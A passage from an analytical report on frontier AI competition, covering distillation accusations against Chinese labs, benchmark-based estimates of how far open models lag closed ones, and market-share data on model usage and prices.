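The ministry also said that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. That comparison is weaker than it sounds, because DeepSeek allows others to distil R1, while Anthropic and OpenAI forbid customers to use their models' answers to build rival models. In Xinhua's report, the ministry did not address the fraudulent accounts, which are the hardest part of the accusation to defend as normal practice.

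Everyone in this dispute has something to gain. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse. Anthropic also supports limits on chip sales to China, and its February post argued that distillation explains a significant part of China's apparent success despite those limits. If that is right, China's progress is not evidence that the limits have failed. The US government wants American companies to lead, and the Chinese government wants Chinese companies to keep their access. In discussing Anthropic's complaint, Fortune (2026) also pointed to the company's own $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

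### How much distillation explains

Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimated that the 16 million exchanges in the February accusation contained between 150 and 400 billion tokens, or very roughly 10,000 to 25,000 per exchange. The table applies this per-exchange range to each laboratory. The figures for Alibaba are the least certain, because its exchanges may have differed in length and its two periods overlap.

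| Laboratory and date of the accusation | Exchanges with Claude | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, February | 150,000 | 1.5 to 4 billion |
| Moonshot AI, February | 3.4 million | 34 to 85 billion |
| MiniMax, February | 13 million | 130 to 325 billion |
| Alibaba, June | 28.8 million | 290 to 720 billion |
| Alibaba, September | 151 million | 1.5 to 3.8 trillion |

For comparison, DeepSeek's set of worked examples for R1 came to about 6.4 billion tokens, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited by CNAS. If the February total were divided equally among the three companies, each share would be about 8 to 21 times as large as that set, though CNAS describes the difference as "orders of magnitude". The actual shares were very unequal. MiniMax's was very large, while DeepSeek's was smaller than the R1 set and made up less than 1 percent of all the exchanges. Anthropic's figures therefore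 support a strong claim about MiniMax and Alibaba and a much weaker one about DeepSeek, though DeepSeek may have taken more from other companies' models.

The volume of copied outputs alone doesn't show how much a student model learned, so Epoch AI looked for cases where outsiders can compare models with and without distillation. The followers' main handicap is computing power, on which Anthropic spent more than ten times as much in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. On a science test, the Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers matched models that had used several times more computing power. On one mathematics test, they matched models that had used at least hundreds of times more. Such large savings may not extend to other skills. Across a wider range of tests, the open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training data, but distillation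 was only one of the techniques used to build it.

Epoch AI offers what it calls a weak guess that distillation narrows a tenfold gap in computing power several times without closing it. A follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power would have the equivalent of 30 percent if distillation made that power go three times as far, and 60 percent if it went six times as far. Either would be enough to keep the follower fairly close to the leader, but not to put it ahead.

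There is evidence that Chinese developers do original research. Lambert argues that imitation alone cannot make a model good at reasoning across many settings, and that a follower must also organise and pay for large-scale trial and error. MiniMax and Zhipu use more computing power for experiments than for their final training runs, so they are evidently still finding many things out for themselves. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, attributes R1's efficiency mainly to a change in reinforcement learning and credits Moonshot with developing its own way of making many AI agents work together. He thinks that preventing the extraction of American models would slow Chinese progress but not stop it. Researchers who spoke to Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, also pointed to K3's technical innovations and noted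 that officials had offered little evidence for their claims.

CNAS, by contrast, argues that distillation helps, because well-run companies in a fiercely competitive market would not go to so much trouble for nothing. China also has few firms that sell expert-written training data, which suggests that its developers get such data elsewhere. A researcher at Fudan University has said that Chinese AI companies must break free from their "reliance on shortcuts". These are reasonable grounds for thinking that distillation helps, but they don't show how much.

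CNAS accepts that nobody can directly measure how much distillation has contributed to Chinese models. That would mean training a model twice, with and without the distilled data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and require data that the companies keep private. Test scores are also inconclusive. Chinese models do better on programming and science than on abstract puzzles, but this could be because programming is easy to distil or because their developers concentrated on skills that customers pay for.

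The timing also casts doubt on the claim that distillation is the core of China's progress. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by an American policy group that wants stronger protection, charts the best American and Chinese models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The gap shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then widened to about 9 by November 2025. The agencies date the campaigns from "at least late 2024", so most of the catching up came before the campaigns they describe, and the gap grew while those campaigns continued. Earlier copying may have gone unnoticed, and without distillation the gap might have grown more. Even so, distillation seems more likely to be a large saving for companies that could already train good models, and more important to some of them than to others.

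### Who owns an answer

Copyright gives developers little help. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court held that American copyright protects only works with a human author, so text a model writes by itself probably belongs to nobody. Trade secret law might cover reasoning the developer hides, but not answers that every customer sees.

OpenAI's terms of use give customers whatever rights exist in the answers, but forbid them to use those answers to develop competing models. The terms bind only those who agree to them, and a laboratory that trains on answers bought through a reseller may never have done so. Even if a developer could prove a breach, it might struggle to collect damages from a company with no assets in the United States. Developers usually just close the reseller's account, and the reseller then opens another.

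Using false identities and stolen payment cards, by contrast, is illegal whatever the user does with the answers. Fedasiuk wants the government to impose sanctions for large-scale fraud of this kind and leave distillation itself alone. He argues that a ban on the technique would be unenforceable. If developers could make their models impossible to distil, they would protect two or three leading laboratories and harm everyone else who builds on those laboratories' work.

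Official proposals focus mostly on foreign companies. In April 2026 the White House promised to help American developers defend themselves and to hold foreign distillers accountable. The same week, a House committee unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would direct the government to identify and punish those distillers. In July the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened sanctions. CNAS defines "adversarial" distillation as work done for a foreign adversary or a company under its control, so an American start-up that did the same thing would fall outside the definition. The start-up would still face a lawsuit for breach of contract, and it would have more to lose than a Chinese company because its assets are in the United States.

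The agencies recommend that developers watch for suspicious patterns of use, share what they find, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. But a customer suspected by mistake would get worse answers without knowing it, and sharing information conflicts with promises of privacy. Amazon's cloud service, for instance, assures customers that it does not show their questions and answers to the companies whose models they use, so Anthropic may be unable to see distillation that happens there.

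### Selling widely and keeping a lead

The surest protection is not to sell the model. Anthropic saw no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it offers only to selected users, while the laboratories it accused made heavy use of models on general sale. Withholding a model also delays copying, because a rival cannot start collecting answers until it has access. Suppose a rival needs one month to collect answers and three to train on them. If the leader sells its model as soon as it is ready, the rival can match it this way after four months at the earliest. If the leader first uses the model privately for six months, the rival needs at least ten.

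But withholding the model means giving up six months of sales, which pay for chips. In the illustrative equation for a race with leaks but no feedback, a head start of 12 and a leak rate of 1.5 gave a gap of 8 points (12 divided by 1.5). If withholding the model cuts the leak rate by a fifth, to 1.2, the gap grows to 10. If the lost revenue also cuts the head start to 9, the gap is 7.5, smaller than if the leader had sold the model. In this example, withholding the model widens the gap only if it reduces the head start by less than a fifth.

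A leader loses less by waiting to sell its best model if it can raise money without selling it, or if it gains a lot from using it in its own research. Most leading developers still sell very capable models to almost anyone outside a few countries, so their followers can learn from the models' outputs. A company that held back its best model would also lose customers to rivals that did not. Distillation therefore limits dominance more while several companies compete for the same customers than it would if one of them no longer needed to compete.

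## Benchmark measurements of how far followers lag

Distillation, published papers and staff who change jobs all help followers catch up. Benchmark scores can show how far behind the followers still are, but not how much each of these factors helps them. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as solving mathematics problems or repairing faulty programs, used to score and compare models. Most estimates of the gap compare the best open-weight model with the best closed one, since many of the strongest followers publish their weights.

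### Turning a score into a lag

To measure a lag, researchers take the score of a follower's new model, find the date when a leading developer first released a model that scored at least as well, and count the time between the two releases. The scores have to be comparable across years, which is difficult because old tests become too easy and developers move on to new ones. The research group Epoch AI deals with this by combining more than 50 benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It estimates a capability, C, for each model and a difficulty, D, for each benchmark, so that the model's expected score on the benchmark is

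1/(1 + e^(−s(C − D))),

where s is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. Two models can therefore share a scale even if they took different tests. Epoch AI fixed the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150 points.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, scored 157.3 in the data Epoch AI used on 1 September. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, released on 5 February, scored 156.2, and its GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March, scored 158.6. The leaders therefore first reached Kimi K3's level on 5 March, so Kimi K3 lagged by 133 days, or 4.4 months.

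GPT-5.4 Pro scores a little higher than Kimi K3, so 4.4 months is a low estimate. Counting from GPT-5.3 Codex, which scores a little lower, gives 5.3 months. Kimi K3's score is also uncertain, with a 90 percent range from 154.7 to 159.7. The lag would be 7.1 months at the bottom of that range and 2.8 months at the top, even if the leaders' scores were exact.

A follower's lag also grows by a month for every month it goes without releasing a better model. By 1 September, no open model had beaten Kimi K3, and Kimi K3's lag had grown to 5.9 months.

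All these figures are backward-looking measures of the time since the leader was at the follower's present level. The follower may need more or less time than that to reach the leader's present level. In July the blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, extended the trends to forecast that Chinese models would match Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in about March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it. That is roughly twice the backward-looking lag, but the forecast depends on both trends continuing.

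### From three months to seven

In October 2025 Epoch AI reported that open-weight models had lagged by an average of three months, or about 7 points, since January 2023. In May 2026 it reported an average lag of four months, or 8 points, since January 2026.

The May estimate uses a lenient test of whether followers have caught up, which shortens the measured lag. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, the researchers took the best open model and looked for the latest date when no leading model was clearly better. They recalculated the index many times from random samples of the benchmark scores. If the open model beat an older leader in at least 5 percent of these recalculations, they counted it as having caught up with that leader. Requiring the open model to have a higher central score than the leader would have made the average lag six months. The 8-point gap also suggests a longer lag.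 The frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so the gap equals about seven months of progress.

In November 2024 Epoch AI had estimated a longer lag, about a year, using individual benchmarks and the computing power used in training. The drop to three months is probably due more to the change in method than to followers catching up faster, because the three-month average also covers 2023 and 2024.

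The table shows how far behind some leading open models were when they came out, based on Epoch AI's September 2026 scores. The shorter lag is measured from the release of the first leading model that scored at least as well as the open model. The longer lag is measured from the release of the best leading model that the open model outscored.

| Open-weight model | Release | Score | Points behind the leader | Lag in months |
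|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | 3.0 | 1.1 to 4.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.1 | 4.2 | 6.7 to 7.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.0 | 7.6 | 5.0 to 6.4 |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | June 2026 | 152.0 | 10.5 | 6.9 to 8.3 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | 5.2 | 4.4 to 5.3 |

The gap in points grew from R1 until June 2026, and then Kimi K3 halved it. The lag in months grew much less after 2025, because the frontier was moving faster. Before reasoning models, the frontier rose by about 6 points a year, so a four-month lag meant a gap of 2 points. At 14 points a year, the same lag means a gap of nearly 5 points. This is Kokotajlo's distinction between a lead in ideas and a lead in time.

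Epoch AI has also estimated the lag for particular skills, and lists these estimates in *Open-weight models*. In September 2026 open models trailed by about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. In October they trailed by six to seven months in cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software, and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best open model. Because these figures come from different tests, they don't show that the general lag grew from four months to seven.

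The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the gap in cyber capabilities between open models and the frontier is shrinking. Its July 2026 paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, puts two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, four to seven months behind the frontier. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. It warned that open models might not repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

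### Do open models catch up faster each time?

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that a single trend across all these years is misleading, because each benchmark is useful only while models still score differently on it. They divided the history of language models into three eras, ran different tests for each, and measured how long open models took to match the closed model that began the era.

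Llama 3.1 matched GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024, about 17 months after OpenAI began selling it. An updated R1 matched OpenAI's o1-preview, the first reasoning model, after 8.5 months. In the current era of models that work as agents, Kimi K2.6 matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. The lag roughly halved with each era.

Three cases are weak evidence of a trend, and the last depends on choosing Opus 4.5 as the starting point. Cloutier and colleagues chose it because it was the first agent that people found reliable. But OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did better on the researchers' own tests, and the first open model to match it took six months. Measured from GPT-5.2, the lag fell from 8.5 months to six, which is much less than half.

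Matching the model that began an era is also easier than matching the current leader. Kimi K2.6 had caught up with Opus 4.5 by April 2026, but it was still 7.6 points behind the best model at the time on the ECI. Faster catch-up limits how long a developer can charge a high price for one model, but the developer can still stay ahead by releasing a series of new ones. Cloutier and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic together released a model every 51 days in the current era, compared with every 213 days in the first.

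### The dispute over Kimi K3

Kimi K3 brought the disagreement about how far followers lag into the news. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had beaten Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest American models on general sale, at front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see). American officials had been relying on estimates that put their country's lead at 6 to 12 months. According to Fortune (2026), analysts had not expected a Chinese model as powerful as Fable until early 2027. Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes a report by Fedasiuk titled "China has caught up in frontier AI".

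Other tests supported a more modest claim. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Kimi K3 behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 scored about 39 percent on the hardest part of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, while some American models scored close to 90 percent.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American government evaluation, found a wide gap in hacking between Kimi K3 and the best American models. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, so the gap was in reliability as well as ability. The models were also tested on 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind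 of attack, running code of its choice on the target, while the best American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

Moonshot's announcement listed 35 benchmarks. By scaling01's count, Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. But 24 of the 35 tested vision or agent tasks, and none tested cybersecurity, biology or very long documents. On the Artificial Analysis index, which gives agent tasks and coding 58 percent of the weight, scaling01 calculated a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months. On the ECI the lag was 4.4 to 5.3 months, and Epoch AI's later score gives the same range.

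Kimi K3 had therefore caught up in some kinds of programming, but it was four or five months behind in general and further behind in mathematics and hacking. Programmers may not prefer the model that scores best on programming tests. Cloutier and colleagues kept using Fable 5 for their daily work even though Kimi K3 outscored it on their combined tests.

### Why the estimates differ

One model's measured lag can change with the choice of tasks. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index. UK AISI put it four months behind on short cyber tasks and almost seven on long attacks, and its lag on the ECI was also almost seven months. A follower that concentrates on skills its customers want will look closest on tests of those skills.

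Training towards public tests makes the lag look shorter. Once the questions are public, a developer can create thousands of similar practice tasks, or fail to remove the questions from its training data. In the first half of 2026, open models were four to six months behind closed models on nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on eight private ones. Each figure measures the time between a closed model first passing a given score and an open model doing so.

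Part of that difference may have other causes. Testers often run Chinese open models through other companies' servers to keep private questions secret, and faulty settings there can lower the models' scores. OpenAI had access to many FrontierMath questions, which could have raised its scores on a supposedly private test. Both problems would make the lag on private tests look too long. Developers also test more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances of a lucky early success. Even so, the gap was smallest around the release of R1 and grew afterwards on both public and private tests, so training towards public questions cannot explain the whole pattern.

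Comparing only open models with closed ones overstates how far behind followers are as a group, because some followers keep their best models closed. When Alibaba released Qwen3.7-Max in May 2026, the model was available only as a service and scored 2.6 points higher than the best open model.

Release dates cause another error, because developers finish their models well before they release them. The lag between completion dates is the lag between release dates, plus the leader's delay before release, minus the follower's. If Anthropic waits three months and Moonshot waits one, a release lag of 4.4 months means a completion lag of 6.4 months. Estimates based on release dates are therefore too short if leaders wait longer than followers, as they probably do when they test more thoroughly for safety. This matters less for comparisons over time. OpenAI waited 218 days after training GPT-4 to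 release it, according to Cloutier and colleagues, who put the delay between Mythos and Fable 5 at about 114 days.

### Models that only the developer can use

Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026. Anthropic announced it for selected users on 7 April, and ordinary customers got a similar model, Fable 5, on 9 June. The company's own developers therefore had that level of AI three and a half months before most of the world could buy it.

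This case allows a rough estimate of a hidden lead. scaling01 converts Anthropic's own figures into an ECI score of about 161 for Mythos Preview, with a 90 percent range of 158 to 166. The best released model on 24 February scored 156.2, about 5 points lower. Fifty-eight days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored above 161. But OpenAI had presumably been using that model internally before its release, and the version of Mythos that Anthropic's staff first used may have been weaker than the final one. Anthropic's real lead over OpenAI may therefore have been a few weeks or nothing.

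Unreleased models have little effect on the usual backward-looking lag. An unreleased model changes Kimi K3's lag only if it reached Kimi K3's score before any released model did. Counting Mythos Preview from its first internal use moves the date that score was first reached from 5 March to 24 February, which lengthens the lag by nine days. The effect on the present gap in points can be much larger, because a developer could pull far ahead with a model that nobody outside the company can score, and every published lag would stay the same.

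### How often first place changes

The leader's rivals include closed models as well as open ones. OpenAI's GPT-4 was the best model on the ECI for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. Epoch AI found in July 2026 that no model since had led for as long as 100 days, and that the median lead was about seven weeks. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed 17 times.

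In many of those changes, OpenAI replaced its own model. In Epoch AI's September data, 17 models took first place after GPT-4, but the leading company changed only nine times. OpenAI held first place for about 80 percent of the time from March 2023 to September 2026, including four unbroken periods of roughly six months or more. Anthropic led for about 16 percent and Google for 3 percent, and no other company led.

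When a new company took first place, it beat the old leader by a median of only 2 points, less than two months of progress at the recent rate. The largest jump was 6.6 points, when OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models in September 2024.

Some of these changes are too small to trust. In June 2026 Epoch AI put Fable 5 one point ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro, as ProPakistani reported. GPT-5.5 Pro led by 0.3 points in the July data, and Fable 5 led again by 0.8 points in September. Neither model had changed, but Epoch AI recalculates every score when it adds new results. The 90 percent range for Fable 5 is more than 6 points wide.

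The September data show a clearer division between two companies and the rest.

| Developer | Best model by 1 September 2026 | Score | Points behind Fable 5 | When any developer first reached this score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 0 | June 2026 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 0.8 | April 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 5.2 | March 2026 |
| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 5.4 | March 2026 |
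| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 6.1 | March 2026 |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 6.3 | February 2026 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 155.2 | 7.3 | February 2026 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 7.3 | February 2026 |

Six developers, three American and three Chinese, are within about 2 points of one another. Their scores don't divide by nationality or openness, since Kimi K3 has open weights and Gemini does not. Google was only 1.6 points behind OpenAI in February. Its September position may understate its ability, because its newest models on the list came from the smaller, cheaper Flash line.

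OpenAI was still near the top in November 2026. After it released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI had the second-best model on its index.

### What pulling away would look like

A developer would be pulling away if its lead over the nearest rival kept growing, in both months and points, over several rounds of releases. One outstanding model is not enough to show this, because rivals have narrowed or closed such leads within months. OpenAI's o1 was 7.5 points ahead of the best model from any other company in December 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 cut that to 3 points within five weeks. In April 2026 GPT-5.5 Pro was 5.8 points ahead of its nearest rival, and Anthropic had closed the gap by June.

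Epoch AI's trend projects a frontier score of about 168 for mid-November 2026, with a 90 percent range from 164 to 174. A model that scored well above 174 would suggest that its developer had sped up, but it would suggest dominance only if rivals failed to follow. On 1 September the frontier score was 162.5, slightly below the trend's 165, and nobody had set a record for 12 weeks.

None of these series shows a single company pulling away. On the ECI, the gap between the leaders and open models widened from January 2025 to June 2026, but Kimi K3 reversed about 70 percent of that widening in a month. The best evidence for a future breakaway is Anthropic's rate of improvement, which scaling01 estimated in July at 25 points a year, compared with 14 for OpenAI. If the two companies started level and kept improving at those rates for a year, Anthropic would be 11 points ahead. Without the estimated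 score for Mythos Preview, Anthropic's rate falls to 18 points a year and the lead to 4. Anthropic also made most of that improvement while catching up with OpenAI, which is usually easier than extending a lead.

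## Market data on shares, prices and investors' reactions

A small lag in capability can go with a large gap in revenue. When Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, the model was four or five months behind the best closed models on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In June, when Moonshot's best model was five or six months behind, the company's revenue was running at about $300 million a year, according to Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*. The world spent perhaps $35 billion on running language models in 2025, the estimate preferred by Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*. Moonshot's share was therefore less than 1 percent even of the previous year's market. On some other measures, though, open models are now ahead.

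### Four ways to measure a market

Regulators usually begin a competition case by working out each company's market share. The four main kinds of data for AI models are developers' revenue, tokens processed, downloads and web traffic. The competition lawyer Stefan Thomas explains in *Market Share Analysis for Closed-Weight and Open-Weight AI Models* (2026) why none of them is enough. Companies deliver models in so many ways that no data set covers the whole market, and the partial ones count different things.

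A company that runs an open model on its own machines adds nothing to the developer's revenue, however much it uses the model. Token counts measure how much text a model processes, so a long, easy task counts for more than a short, difficult one. A hobbyist who tries a model once and a bank that uses it for a million customers may each count as one download. Web traffic includes visits to chatbot sites but leaves out programs that call a model directly. Thomas concludes that where regulators cannot establish market shares, they should examine the effects of competition directly, and that they need more survey evidence.

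Spending data from Ramp, which provides payment cards and expense software to American businesses, show two developers well ahead. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that in October 2026, 44.8 percent of Ramp's customers paid Anthropic, 40.6 percent paid OpenAI and 6.3 percent paid SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok. Only 56.8 percent paid for any AI, so at least 28.6 percent, or about half of those who paid for AI, must have paid both Anthropic and OpenAI.

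These percentages measure numbers of customers rather than spending. According to Kharazian, 1 percent of businesses provide 80 percent of OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue. The top 1 percent of spenders pay a median of $10,200 per employee per month, while the median firm pays about $16. If a few of the biggest spenders changed supplier, revenue could shift substantially while Ramp's index hardly changed.

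Market shares look very different when measured in tokens. OpenRouter is a marketplace that lets programmers use hundreds of models through a single connection. Open-weight models processed 31 percent of its tokens in the first week of December 2025 and 78 percent in the week of 23 November 2026, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026). Closed models still received nearly three-quarters of the spending on the marketplace.

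The difference comes partly from AI agents, programs that call a model many times to finish one task and process their earlier work again at every step. In October the average request from an agent on OpenRouter contained 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for a request from a person. Most of those tokens were input, which costs much less than the text a model generates. By November agents accounted for 79 percent of tokens and 54 percent of spending, but only 21 percent of requests. One programmer running an agent on a cheap open model can therefore use more tokens than many people asking Claude questions.

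### Where the "four percent" comes from

Open models account for about a third of use but only about 4 percent of revenue, according to the first edition of Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). These are probably the best-known figures in this debate, and Krikorian repeated them in Tech Policy Press as a statement about the world's AI work.

The one-third and 4 percent figures seem to come from different periods. UC Today's *Mozilla Report* notes that Mozilla drew on the study by Nagle and Yue, which used OpenRouter data from May to September 2025. A summary of that study, Linux Foundation's *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era*, gives closed models 80 percent of use and 96 percent of revenue, which leaves 20 and 4 percent for open models. Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* also cites Mozilla's report, but gives open models 20 percent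 of tokens and 4 percent of revenue. The one-third figure is close to OpenRouter's for December 2025, so Mozilla may have set a later measurement beside the older 4 percent.

The arithmetic supports this. If open models have 20 percent of tokens and 4 percent of revenue, closed models must cost six times as much per token as open models, which is the ratio Nagle and Yue found. If open models have a third of tokens and the same 4 percent of revenue, the ratio must be twelve.

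More recent figures differ greatly from both versions.

| Source and measure | Earlier share for open models | Later share for open models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter, tokens | 20% (May to September 2025) | 78% (late November 2026) |
| OpenRouter, spending | 4% (May to September 2025) | Just over 25% (November 2026) |
| Vercel, tokens | 11% (April 2026) | 56% (August 2026) |

Vercel runs a similar service for software developers. Its April figure comes from Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI*, and its August figure from Kitson's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (2026). Constellation Research warns against treating one gateway as the whole market.

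The same warning applies to OpenRouter, which handled just under 1 percent of the market in 2025. Nagle told MIT Sloan that its users are more willing than most to use open models, because it is built for switching between models. Its data therefore probably overstate how popular open models are among paying customers generally. But OpenRouter cannot count the models that people run on their own machines. The 4 percent figure is out of date for OpenRouter, and nobody has a reliable worldwide figure.

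Sales can also grow while market share falls. Taboga estimates that the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 64 percent of OpenRouter's tokens in January 2025 to 23 percent in July 2026. Over the same period, weekly use of these models rose almost fortyfold, from 0.34 trillion tokens to 13.2 trillion.

### Entry, turnover and switching

The most detailed study of competition between models is *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* by Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025). They collected a year of price and usage data from OpenRouter's public pages and checked many of the results against data on companies that buy models through Microsoft's Azure cloud.

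Between January and December 2025, the number of models on sale rose from 253 to 651, the number of developers from 43 to 85, and the number of companies that host models and sell access to them from 27 to 90. Most of the new developers specialised in open models, while the number of closed developers stayed fairly stable. Some open models were each available from more than 20 hosts, so no single company could set their price.

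The leading model usually kept first place for only a few months. The ten most popular models at the end of the study held only 20 percent of the market four months earlier, and none existed ten months earlier. Anthropic, Google and xAI each led at some point during the year. Different models also led for different kinds of work. Programmers used models close to the frontier, while people who wanted translation or role-play chose much weaker ones. A new Sonnet model from Anthropic took customers mainly from the previous Sonnet and hardly affected other companies.

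Individual firms spread their work across models less than these totals suggest. More than half used only one model in any given month. The proportion using several had doubled since 2023, but most of those firms still gave over 90 percent of their work to one model. Demirer and colleagues think firms were mostly trying out alternatives rather than dividing their work between suppliers.

Price had a small effect in the short run. Demirer and colleagues studied day-to-day differences in what hosts charged for the same model and found that a 10 percent price cut increased a host's use by only slightly more than 10 percent. That is a much smaller response than one would expect when customers can buy the identical model elsewhere, although hosts also differ in speed and reliability, and customers may respond more over several months.

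Most customers stay with what they have, and this inertia can tip a market towards one firm. But it did not keep any developer in first place for the whole of 2025, perhaps because the market was growing so fast that new customers and new uses counted for more than old habits.

### Why buyers pay more for closed models

Nagle and Yue compared the benchmark scores and prices of each closed model on OpenRouter with those of the open models available at the same time. On average, open models scored about 90 percent as high as closed ones. Some customers still paid for a closed model when an open one scored higher and cost less. If all those customers had switched, the average price would have fallen by more than 70 percent. Nagle and Yue extrapolate this to a worldwide saving of $24.8 billion in 2025.

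That number is scaled up from less than 1 percent of the market. Other estimates of the market's size and other ways of matching models give results from $20 billion to $48 billion. These figures also leave out chatbot subscriptions, which are a large part of the industry.

Nagle and Yue's calculation does not show that buyers were wasting money. They suggest that customers may find it expensive or difficult to switch, trust certain brands or avoid foreign models, but they cannot distinguish between these explanations. Customers may also value abilities that benchmarks measure badly.

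Price per token can also exaggerate how much a cheaper model saves. Kimi K3's list prices were 70 percent below those of Claude Fable 5, but it used unusually many tokens per answer. Taboga reports that running a full set of tests cost about $2,400 on Kimi K3 and $5,600 on Fable 5, a saving of 57 percent. Kimi K3 also produced text less than half as fast as Fable 5.

In Mozilla's developer survey, 27 percent of 1,411 developers named the cost of computing as a difficulty with open models, 26 percent named security, privacy or compliance, and 24 percent named maintenance. Only 17 percent said the models were not good enough. Open models were also 12 percentage points less likely than closed ones to be used in a finished product. Mozilla promotes open software, which makes its unfavorable findings about open models more believable.

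Taboga's explanation is that most customers buy a service, of which the model is only one part. They also want the software that connects the model to their files and tools, often called a harness, as well as enough machines to answer quickly and a supplier they can hold to a contract. Publishing the weights gives them none of this. Krikorian worries that closed developers now use the harness to lock customers in. A company that stores its records and working habits in one developer's harness may find it expensive to leave, even if a better model appears.

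Some companies do leave closed models for open ones. The start-up Lindy reportedly moved all its work from Claude to DeepSeek and saved several million dollars, and the payments company Stripe cut its costs by 73 percent by moving to open models. Both are technology companies with skilled engineers, so a hospital or a law firm would probably find the move harder.

### Who makes the models people download

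*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) studies the complete download records of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. The records cover 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads between June 2020 and August 2025. Most of the paper's comparisons count only downloads within a year of a model's creation, because automated programs keep downloading some old models that hardly anyone uses.

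Google, Meta and OpenAI together had between 40 and 60 percent of downloads before late 2022. Their share fell sharply as individuals and online groups began adapting image generators and, later, language models. Among models created in the year to August 2025, Chinese organisations had 17.1 percent of downloads and American ones 15.8 percent. Unaffiliated individuals had about a third, and international online groups nearly a quarter.

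Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which is the sum of the squares of companies' market shares. It is 1 if one company has the whole market and 0.1 if ten companies have equal shares. In the year to August 2025, the ten largest developers together had 53 percent of downloads, and their shares imply an index of only about 0.05.

That figure understates the influence of the original developers. The largest "developer", with 16.4 percent, was lmstudio-community, an online group that repackages other people's models to run on ordinary computers. DeepSeek came second with 9.6 percent, and Alibaba's Qwen team had 4.6 percent. But even if every model from lmstudio-community were a Qwen model, the index would rise only to about 0.07.

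*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), which tracks about 1,500 of the main open language models, found that Chinese models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025 and then widened their lead. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and several other Chinese companies all publish popular models, so no single company is responsible for the lead.

Downloads are weak evidence of power, because a download brings the developer no money and does not oblige anyone to use the model. In *How big is the open model economy today?*, Lambert (2026) calls all the available measures of open-model adoption "incredibly imprecise". The safest conclusion is that no developer dominates the supply of open models or has yet become rich from their popularity.

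### Whether open models hold prices down

The threat of customers switching to a free model might limit what a closed developer charges, even if few actually switch. The average price per token fell by 84 percent on OpenRouter between early January and late November 2026, and by 23 percent on Vercel in August. Kharazian reports a fall of 21 percent in a single month.

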